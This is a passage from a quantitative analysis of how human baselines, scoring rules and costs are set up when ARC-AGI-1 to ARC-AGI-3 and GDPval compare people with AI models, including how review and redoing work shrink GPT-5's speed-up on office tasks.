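The rule also does not equalize the work behind each guess. The GPT-4o system generated about 8,000 candidate programs before choosing what to submit. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) mentions one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower version, used 138,000 on the same puzzle, although both were allowed two guesses.

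### The ARC-AGI-2 study

ARC Prize tested its new puzzles on members of the public in San Diego. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that 407 people took part in 515 sessions of 90 minutes, working alone at computers in a conference room. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle they solved. Neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted how well they did.

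The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 8,277 of them, or 62%. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Chollet and colleagues count any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on counts as having failed it. Someone who returned to a puzzle later may count twice. The 62% may also include people who needed more than two guesses. ARC Prize counted only the first two guesses when selecting puzzles, which suggests that participants could make more.

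ARC Prize left many of these candidate puzzles out of ARC-AGI-2, keeping only those that at least two people had solved within two guesses. It then made three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, balanced so that average human accuracy differed between sets by no more than one percentage point. One set is public, one is fully private, and the "semi-private" set is unpublished but used to test commercial models. Another 1,000 public puzzles are for training.

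### Human scores from 53% to 100%

| Human score | Puzzles | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | ARC-AGI-1, private | The better of two people who tried all 100 puzzles |
| 64.2% | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | Average crowd worker with three guesses |
| 100% | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | ARC-AGI-2, after selection | Average success rate per puzzle |
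| 66% | ARC-AGI-2, after selection | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| 62% | All candidates for ARC-AGI-2 | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
| 60% | ARC-AGI-2 | Average in ARC Prize's launch table |
| 53% or lower | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | A forum author's estimate |

The 98% human score on ARC-AGI-1 and the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 are not directly comparable. One person attempted all 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and solved 98. A second person scored 97%, and between them they solved every puzzle. The ARC-AGI-2 study has no such individual result. At the median pace, its 120 puzzles would take one person about six hours, four times the length of a session. Comparing the two figures directly could also suggest that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, although its designers meant it to demand more thought.

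The launch table gives 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for a panel of "at least 2 humans". According to a note below the table, the ARC-AGI-1 panel figures come from the public evaluation puzzles, so the 98% may be rounded from *H-ARC*, where 97.8% of those puzzles were solved by at least one worker within two guesses. The table also lists 64.2% for the average person under a heading of two guesses, but that number matches the crowd workers' average with three guesses. Their average with two was 60.2%.

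The crowd workers' average is also uncertain because 242 of the 946 workers with data on the evaluation puzzles left before finishing. The three-guess average would fall to 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they didn't attempt, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic.

Workers also varied widely around the average. A third solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. If every worker had a 64.2% chance of solving each of five puzzles, only 11% would have solved all five and under 1% would have solved none. Some workers tried fewer than five, which exaggerates the contrast, but a system that beats the average worker may still be well behind the best third.

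On ARC-AGI-2, the 75% and 66% differ because they are averaged differently. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while eight people try another and four solve it. The average success rate per puzzle is 75%, but only six of the ten attempts succeeded. The 75% probably also includes puzzles from the training set, where ARC Prize put the ones most people found easy. The first version of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) used the 66% to describe the average test-taker, whereas the January 2026 revision applies it to all attempts together.

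### Is 53% too low?

The forum author's estimate starts from a chart in the paper, which seems to show that an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that about 9 to 10 people tried each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives a solve rate of 53%, and dividing by 10 gives 48%.

The success rate may use the wrong denominator. ARC Prize tested 1,417 puzzles and counted 13,405 attempts, or 9.5 per puzzle, which agrees with "9 to 10". But about a third of the puzzles have more than one test grid, and the study counted an attempt at each grid separately. There were 1,848 test grids, so the average was only 7.3 attempts per grid. If the chart also counts solvers per test grid, the success rate is 4.8/7.3, or 66%.

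This is the average ARC Prize gives for the public evaluation puzzles in *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the notes published with the puzzles. Since the semi-private set should be within a percentage point of the public one, 66% is probably the better estimate for both. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it assumes that the semi-private puzzles got about as many attempts as the rest. The 60% in the launch table may be lower simply because ARC Prize published it in March 2025, and testing continued until May.

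### What pooling people does

Even if the forum author is right about the average, the panel's score of 100% is unsurprising. Suppose nine people each solve a puzzle with probability 0.53, independently. All nine fail with probability 0.47^9, or 0.1%, and exactly one succeeds with probability 9 × 0.53 × 0.47^8, or 1.1%. At least two therefore succeed 98.8% of the time, which would give the panel a nearly perfect score.

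The panel is somewhat weaker because puzzles differ in difficulty. Corrected for the noise from having only about ten people per puzzle, the spread of success rates in *H-ARC* implies a correlation of roughly one seventh between two people's results on the same puzzle. With that correlation and the beta distribution from the earlier example of repeated attempts, at least two of nine people would succeed on 92% of puzzles instead of 98.8%.

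ARC Prize then removed the puzzles below the bar, so the final figure had to be 100%. According to the forum author's reading of the chart, more than 300 candidate puzzles fell short, about a fifth of those tested if the chart counts whole puzzles. The 100% is still a useful quality check, because a puzzle that two strangers solved almost certainly has an answer that people can find. It isn't a score that any person or group achieved on puzzles chosen beforehand.

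A puzzle passed if two people had each solved at least one of its test grids, so a puzzle with two test grids could pass without anyone solving both. This is slightly looser than the definition of "solved" in ARC Prize's notes, which requires every test grid to be right.

Some very hard puzzles will have passed selection by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, at least two of nine testers will still solve it 23% of the time, and the recorded success rate will then be at least 22%, more than double the true one. METR found the same kind of error in its speedrun agents, whose best results shrank when it tested them again. Here the error overstates human performance, so new participants would probably score a little lower on the selected puzzles. The effect on the overall average is small, about 1.5 percentage points in the model with a correlation of one seventh.

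Anyone using a panel without ARC Prize's answer key would also have to choose among the panel's answers. Two people who produce the same large grid are probably both right, but a tempting misreading of the rule could lead several people to the same wrong answer.

### Where the $17 comes from

ARC Prize's launch table lists the same human cost, $17 per puzzle, for the panel that scored 100% and for the average person, who scored 60%. eWeek (2025) reported only the 60% average at $17. The Decoder reported only the panel's perfect score, at about $17, and described the panel as experts, although the participants were ordinary members of the public.

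The two prices can't both be right. ARC Prize based the $17 on the attendance fee and the $5 reward, and added that only 70% of the people who registered turned up. It didn't publish the calculation, but the study's totals allow a rough reconstruction. At a middle fee of $132.50, 515 sessions cost about $68,200. Paying $5 for each of the 8,277 solved test grids adds about $41,400, for a total of about $109,600, or $8.20 per attempt and $13.20 per solved test grid.

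The reward was for a whole puzzle, not a test grid, which may account for the rest. Each puzzle had about 1.3 test grids on average, so 8,277 solved grids correspond to roughly 6,350 solved puzzles. The cost per solved puzzle is then about $15.70 with the middle fee and $17.20 with the highest. The match with $17 could be a coincidence, because the launch came before the last round of testing, but $17 makes sense as the price of one person's correct solution, including the cost of other people's failed attempts.

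The panel cost far more, at about $77 per puzzle for everyone who tried it ($109,600 divided by 1,417 puzzles). Even if ARC Prize had stopped testing each grid after the second correct solution, it would have needed an average of 3.2 attempts, at a cost of $26.

None of these figures includes the cost of the room, the staff or recruiting participants. ARC Prize still considers $17 too high a measure of what human intelligence costs, and believes the true limit is $2 to $5 per puzzle.

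### Paying for 2.3 minutes

The average session had 26 attempts and 16 solved test grids, and cost $213. That is $142 an hour, close to the $150 an hour in earlier examples, but the pay had to attract strangers to a conference room at a fixed time. Someone doing the same puzzles as part of a job could cost much less.

| Basis for the price | Cost per attempt | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| The study's total payments, per test grid | $8.20 | $13.20 |
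| 2.3 minutes at $142 an hour | $5.40 | $8.80 |
| 2.3 minutes at $25 an hour | $0.96 | $1.55 |
| *H-ARC*'s $10 for five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | $2.00 | $3.30 |

The first three rows use the 62% success rate, and the last uses the crowd workers' 60.2% rate with two guesses. Workers in *H-ARC* also received a bonus of at most $1 each. The $25 hourly wage is invented.

The gap between the first two rows comes from the time participants spent on the survey, on the tutorial and between puzzles. The much larger gap between the second and third rows comes only from the hourly rate. ARC Prize's $2 to $5 falls between the figures for the two rates, so it seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary workplace. But participants might not have worked as hard for $25 an hour, and nobody has measured the score at that wage.

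### Did 90-minute sessions encourage skipping?

The payment scheme gave participants a reason to abandon hard puzzles. They earned $5 per solution and had a fixed time and an apparently ample supply of puzzles. The average participant solved 16 puzzles per session, earning about $0.89 in rewards per minute. Suppose a participant is stuck and thinks that four more minutes would give a 40% chance of success. Those minutes are worth $2 in expected rewards if the participant stays, compared with about $3.60 if they move on to other puzzles.

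The timings are consistent with people skipping some puzzles. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes and all attempts 2.3, so failures can't typically have lasted much longer than successes. People determined to solve every puzzle would presumably have spent longer on the ones they couldn't solve. The crowd workers in *H-ARC*, whose base pay didn't depend on speed or success, spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per guess on evaluation puzzles. That is about two and a half times the San Diego average of 2.7 minutes, even though the *H-ARC* puzzles were meant to be easier. However, the crowd workers were at home, and their times may include breaks.

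There is also evidence against the idea that participants went fast by skipping puzzles. ARC Prize told them to take the puzzles in order, most of them did, and some went back to puzzles they had failed. Participants who solved more puzzles per minute were also more accurate, but this doesn't rule out skipping, because solutions per minute depend partly on accuracy and the two would tend to rise together anyway.

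If people skipped hard puzzles, the human average understates what they could do with more patience. Skipping would also have made them look cheaper, because time spent on easy puzzles yields more solutions per dollar. A study could measure this by giving some people a fixed list of puzzles and paying them only for the share they solve. Until someone does that, the 60% and the $17 should be read as results for people working quickly for a reward.

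### Which human scores AI systems have passed

When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, no public AI system scored above single digits on it. ARC-AGI-1 was already close to saturation, but at a high price. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% on it in December 2024, at an estimated $200 per puzzle. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also describe software by the company Poetiq that makes a model refine its answers repeatedly. The software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. Each additional solution therefore cost about $131, ten times as much as a solution by a person in San Diego.

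GPT-5.2 reached almost the same score, 52.9%, for $1.90. Later results come from ARC Prize's posts in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published in July. (ARC-AGI-3, the successor, replaces the grids with interactive environments.)

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solution | Highest human average passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
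| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.90 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.60 | Level with 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 | 53%, narrowly |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 | $2.70 | 62%, narrowly |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% | not stated | – | 75% |

With 120 puzzles, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the close results are effectively ties. Whether GPT-5.2 matched the average person depends on which human average is used. If 66% is right, GPT-5.2 was still well behind, and Opus 4.8 at low effort was probably slightly behind too. Opus 5 is well ahead whichever average is used.

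Reports of when AI first passed the human average depend just as much on the source. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* credits GPT-5.2, running with Poetiq's software, with doing so at 75%. Poetiq reported this score itself, apparently on the public puzzles, and ARC Prize had not verified it on the semi-private set.

On ARC-AGI-1, Opus 5 scored 97.5%, between the scores of the two people who tried the private puzzles and far above the crowd workers' average. Opus 4.8 had already scored 88.0% at low effort for $0.67 per puzzle, or about $0.76 per solution, less than a quarter of the crowd workers' cost. The comparison probably favors the crowd workers, because they were tested on the public evaluation puzzles, which are generally easier than the private ones.

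The cost ranking on ARC-AGI-2 is less secure. A solution by Opus 4.8 at low effort costs $2.70, a fifth of the $13.20 that ARC Prize paid people per solved test grid. The Opus price is within the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize considers realistic for people, but above the $1.55 for a person who earns $25 an hour and works at the same pace. AI prices have probably fallen since. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the model scores above 90% on both benchmarks at a "negligible" cost, but gives no cost figure. ARC Prize, however, describes Opus 5 as slightly more expensive than earlier leaders.

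Preparation isn't matched either. The people in San Diego had a short tutorial, whereas developers can train models on the 1,000 public training puzzles and on many more that they generate themselves. Chollet and colleagues warn that the semi-private puzzles have passed through commercial systems and could have leaked, and they suspect that familiarity with the format now inflates models' scores. The costs per puzzle exclude the cost of training models on puzzles. They also exclude the cost of people's education, though its purpose wasn't to prepare them for grid puzzles.

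No system in the table has reached the panel's 100%, but each was tested alone. For about $17 per puzzle, a buyer could run GPT-5.2 nine times and apply the panel's rule, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least two runs solve it. If the runs were independent, they would pass on 98.8% of puzzles, the same as nine independent people with the same average score. If their failures were as correlated as those of the small mathematics models discussed earlier (0.5), they would pass on about 74%. In that case, people would gain more from pooling than copies of one model would, because different people fail on different puzzles. GPT-5.2 would also score 100% under the same rule if ARC Prize removed every puzzle that fewer than two of its runs had solved.

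## Counting actions against the median player in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of its predecessors with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to find out what these controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Nothing moves while the player thinks. Like ARC-AGI-2, it has three sets of games, with 25 in the public set, 55 in the semi-private set and 55 in the fully private set. The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI systems.

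The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs to finish each level, compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines an action as a move or command that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls inside the model don't count. The benchmark therefore compares how much people and AI systems have to try out and observe before they can finish a level, without matching them on time or money. A player with a low count needed little trial and error, but may still have been slow or expensive.

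### What people achieved

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before, with the same prompt and list of controls that AI systems get.

People see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive the grid as text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format isn't what limits models' scores. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software from Duke University that manages the model's work. But on another game, it scored 0% both with and without the software.

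ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, pooling people gives a much higher figure than one person would reach. In ARC Prize's published table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a full solution. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, and without it the figure is 45%. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

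Four of the people who failed bp35 finished eight of its nine levels. In su15, which also has nine levels, only the three solvers got past the fourth.

The time limits probably caused few of the failures. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, but the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successes. Most people who failed seem to have given up, perhaps because the $5 reward encouraged them to move on, as in the ARC-AGI-2 study. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that some participants rushed through games this way, and it excludes their sessions. It also counts a play as an attempt only if it has more than 30 actions. Both choices probably raise the human success rate.

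### How actions become a score

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system takes *a* actions, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped at 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

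Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 32 | 115% (capped) |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% |

The agent scores (1.15 + 2 + 0.75 + 4.6 + 0)/15, or 57%. Finishing level 5 in 50 actions would have raised this to 90%.

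To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that takes more than five times the baseline number of actions on a level, a limit that people did not have. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the limit's effect on scores negligible, since such an agent would earn at most 4% on that level. But levels come in sequence, so if stopping ends the game, the agent also scores zero on every later level. In that case, an agent that needs six times the baseline on level 1 and then matches the baseline would score 94% without the limit and 0% with it.

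### Who the median player is

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-best result whether four or five people finish. The forum commenter momom2 criticises the exclusion of people who failed.

This makes the baseline stricter on hard levels. When only two or three people finish a level, the baseline is the second-best result. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which has the greatest weight. On the last level of bp35, for example, the "median player" is the second best of 14.

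A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given that 42% of plays end in a full solution, since people who stop partway earn some credit and people who finish slowly lose some.

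### The April 2026 changes

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline was the second-best player on each level and the cap was 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median player and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April.

ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. If the second-best player happened to choose well, anyone who chose badly lost credit for bad luck. If the second-best person takes 20 actions on a level, the median person 30 and an agent 40, the change raises the agent's score for that level from 25% to 56%.

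The higher cap addresses a different problem. Some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100%, because their results on the other levels could not offset the weak one. In a five-level game, a player who takes 25 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 20, and is far ahead on the others would score 88% under the old cap and 98% under the new one.

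ARC Prize puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. Models that scored below 1% had little to gain. The figure seems low for people, even though the baseline stayed the same on levels that few of them finished.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The scores below are from the semi-private games. The first one uses the April scoring rule, although the model ran in March.

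| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% | not stated |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because time was short, so its best possible score may be higher.

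ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores to how each set-up handles memory. In the Standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had shown a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping that model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens.

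Comparing scores across the two set-ups is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in the Standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in that set-up.

ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models because it gives every provider the same interface. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. Neither set-up exactly matches the human conditions, because Astra can keep written notes in both and the participants had no scratch pad.

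Astra probably beat the average tester even with the Standard set-up. It scored 62.7%, above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for people, and did so on harder games, on which people would presumably finish fewer levels. Opus 5's 30.16% is harder to compare with human performance, because nobody has published a human average for the semi-private games.

The caps also hide part of Astra's lead. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Completing a level in half the baseline number of actions would score 400% without the cap, but scores 115% with it, and a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later models therefore have almost no room to improve on 99.9%, however few actions they need. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports that models running in well-designed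 software are also close to the limit on the public games.

### The same games at equal cost

Comparing by cost reverses the result. Astra's best run cost an average of $342 per game over 55 games. ARC Prize divides a $115 fee by nine games to get a human cost of $12.78 per attempted game. With the $130 fee, the $5 reward and the 42% success rate from the public games, a full solution by a person costs about $39. If people solved only one in five of the harder semi-private games, each solution would cost about $77, still less than a quarter of Astra's cost per game.

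ARC Prize also gives a much lower human figure, 0.067 cents per game, for the electricity that would power a brain. It considers this a closer comparison with AI. But Astra's bill is a market price, which covers far more than electricity, and nobody can hire a person for the cost of the energy their brain uses. A fair energy comparison would need to count the electricity Astra's processors use.

### Thinking time and the clock

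This scoring rule counts actions but not thinking time, so an AI system can consider a move for as long as its budget allows. The human players had limited time, and ARC Prize paid them for solving games, not for using fewer actions. Suppose a level takes either 20 actions after a minute of planning or 60 quick actions at half a second each. A person who wants to solve as many games as possible should take the 60 quick actions, which need only 30 seconds. An agent that plans first and takes 20 actions would then appear three times as efficient, even if the person could have found the same plan.

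People do seem to use actions freely. Liu and colleagues recorded 144 successful plays of the public games by people who spoke their thoughts aloud. These plays took about 950 actions each, which would leave under two seconds per action within ARC Prize's 30-minute limit. Liu and colleagues also found that people explored without a definite hypothesis more often than AI agents did. People may naturally learn this way, but they might also explore like this because actions take them so little time and effort.

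Models aren't told how the score works either, but people have less reason to stop and plan because their time is limited. Astra's 51.7% saving in actions therefore probably overstates its advantage over people with an equal reason to plan. A study could measure by how much if it removed the time limit and paid people according to their score.

Long deliberation doesn't explain all of Astra's success, though. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. That run cost $23,457, more than the $17,332 run at maximum effort. Reasoning effort mattered much more in the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum.

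Counting actions but not thinking is reasonable when each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous, as with an experiment that takes a week or a robot that can break things. It suits most office work less well, because a wrong click is easy to undo and an employee's time costs money.

ARC Prize's competition comes closer to matching time. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries run offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours. If an entry plays all 55 fully private games one after another, it has an average of just under ten minutes per game, about the same as people who played nine games in 90 minutes. The official tests of commercial models have no comparable published time. ARC Prize reports that Astra's Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast as its Standard runs on games that both solved, but it does not report how many minutes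 either took.

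## Office and professional tasks: time, price and review in GDPval and a workflow study

In ARC-AGI-3, software registers when a player has finished a level, so nobody has to check the result. Most office work has no automatic check, so somebody has to read the report or spreadsheet before using it, and that person's time can cost far more than running the AI system that produced it. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, accounts for this review time. It estimates that GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as an expert, but that an expert who checks its output and redoes the failures saves only about a tenth of their time.

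### How GDPval compares people and models

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 mostly computer-based occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) mentions legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans among the work products. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and an expert's finished work. Reviewers checked every task at least three times.

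Other experts from the same occupation graded the work by ranking two or more unlabelled pieces, with the request and files in front of them. Each model made three attempts at each public task, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the human's or better, the highest share of any model.

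GDPval therefore compares single attempts without matching their time or cost. The experts have some advantages, because the tasks come from their own work and went through several rounds of revision. A colleague given the same request without preparation would probably do somewhat worse.

The experts also reported how long each task takes in practice, and reviewers checked these estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying the hours by the occupation's median wage, which leaves out employers' overheads. They note that hiring people this experienced probably costs more than the median wage. The public tasks averaged 404 minutes and $361.

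### Three ways to use the output

H is the expert's time for a task, M is the model's time, and R is the time an expert needs to review the model's output. The win rate w is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work. The same formulas apply to cost, with dollars in place of minutes.

If the expert uses the output directly, the speed-up is H/M. This ignores quality entirely.

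If the expert tries the model once, reviews the output and does the task alone when the output isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

If the expert allows up to n tries before doing the task alone, the expected time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w + (1 − w)^n × H

The fraction in the first term is the expected number of tries, and (1 − w)^n is the chance that all n tries fail. As n grows, the total approaches (M + R)/w.

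Patwardhan and colleagues estimated R from the time graders took when they first graded a task, which averaged 109 minutes, or $86. Each cell in the table of their results shows how many times faster and how many times cheaper the work becomes. Their figures for several tries match the formula with no limit on n.

| Model | Win rate | Output used directly | One try | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
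| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 1.28 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |

Including review time completely reverses the models' ranking by speed. GPT-4o has by far the largest speed advantage when nobody checks its work, but it is the only model here that makes the expert slower once someone does.

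### An average task with GPT-5

Dividing the human averages by GPT-5's ratios gives about 4.5 minutes and $0.76 for one attempt. The next table shows an average task under each scenario. It adds a row for an expert who reviews the output but never has to redo it, and rows for two and three attempts.

| Scenario | Minutes | Times faster | Cost | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 404 | 1 | $361 | 1 |
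| Output used directly | 4.5 | 90 | $0.76 | 474 |
| Review, but no redoing | 113 | 3.6 | $87 | 4.2 |
| One try, then redo failures | 360 | 1.12 | $307 | 1.18 |
| Up to two tries | 333 | 1.21 | $274 | 1.32 |
| Up to three tries | 317 | 1.28 | $254 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited tries | 291 | 1.39 | $222 | 1.62 |

Review alone cuts the speed-up from 90 times to 3.6 times. Redoing the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 lost adds 246 minutes on average and removes most of the remaining speed-up. Even if GPT-5 were free and instant, one try would make the expert only 1.14 times as fast. Each percentage point added to the win rate saves about four minutes, nearly as long as GPT-5 takes to run. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points by instructing it to check its files and formatting, which by this formula would save 20 minutes per task.

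The hourly wage mattered a lot in the ARC-AGI and NanoGPT comparisons, but it hardly matters here once review and redoing are counted. Doubling it would double the advantage of using the output directly, from 474 to about 950. The saving from one try would stay at 1.18, because the human work of reviewing and redoing would also cost twice as much. A cheaper reviewer would improve that ratio if they could recognise bad work as reliably as an expert.

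### How firm the small savings are

A saving of 44 minutes on a 404-minute task could easily disappear, because the formulas leave out the time needed to write the request. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. If an expert needs more than 44 extra minutes to write a full request and collect the files, one try with GPT-5 saves no time.

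The human times are also uncertain because they are experts' own estimates. If the true average were 291 minutes, GPT-5 would save no time however many tries it got. The true average could also be higher than estimated, since the paper gives another average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the one-try speed-up to 1.24.

Using the average task time also overstates the speed-up. Models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often on longer ones, so the tasks that experts have to redo are longer than average. As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks take 100 minutes and the other half 708, which keeps the average at 404. If GPT-5 wins on 50% of the short tasks and 28% of the long ones, its overall win rate is still 39%. Redoing the failures then takes an average of 280 minutes per task instead of 246, and the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

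In other ways, the estimates understate the time the model saves. They add the full 404 minutes for every failure, although some failures, such as bad formatting, may need only a small repair. If the average repair took half as long as redoing the task, one try would make the expert 1.7 times as fast. The estimates also leave out the review that a person's own work often gets. If human work needed the same 109 minutes of review, one try would make the expert 1.20 times as fast.

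The largest correction comes from counting only unusable outputs as failures, since an output can lose to an expert's work and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, about 48% were usable but weaker than the human's work, and in 23% the new experts preferred GPT-5's work. If an expert tried GPT-5 once on each task and redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, about 18% of all tasks, a task would take 185 minutes and cost $151 on average. That is 2.2 times as fast as an expert working without GPT-5, at less than half the cost. This estimate is probably more relevant for a buyer who needs adequate work rather than the better of two versions.

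### When another try is worth a review

Each extra try adds M + R in time or money and saves H with probability w, so it is worthwhile when w is above (M + R)/H. For GPT-5, this threshold is 28% for time and 24% for cost. GPT-4o's win rate is far below both, so each extra try with it adds more time and cost than it saves on average.

But the benefit of a second try depends on GPT-5's win rate on tasks where its first try failed. If GPT-5 always won on the same 39% of tasks, allowing a second try would raise the expected time to 429 minutes, longer than the expert needs alone.

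Under the beta distribution from the earlier example of repeated attempts, the chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first fails is w(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. A second attempt saves time only if ρ is below about 0.28, and money only if ρ is below about 0.38. The small mathematics models had correlations between 0.41 and 0.61. If GPT-5's attempts at office tasks were that closely correlated, a second attempt would save experts neither time nor money.

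Patwardhan and colleagues instead expect later tries to go better, because the expert corrects the request and needs less time to review a familiar task. That seems plausible if the first try failed because of a misunderstood instruction, but less so if the model can't do the task. The published speed-up of 1.39 for unlimited tries therefore needs more evidence than the speed-up of 1.12 for one try.

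### Errors that the reviewer misses

All the scenarios with review assume that the expert recognises a bad output. GDPval's graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives partial credit when one of them calls a tie. Much of this disagreement may be about taste, so it doesn't mean that experts miss three errors in ten. The graders' 109 minutes is also an imperfect guide to review at work. They spent part of that time reading a human version of the same task and explaining their choice, which a reviewer at work doesn't have to do. But having the human version also makes a wrong figure easier to notice, and a reviewer at work has nothing to compare the output with.

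An undetected error saves the cost of redoing the task and later causes a loss L. If a share q of outputs is unusable and the reviewer misses a share m of those, the expected cost rises by

q × m × (L − H)

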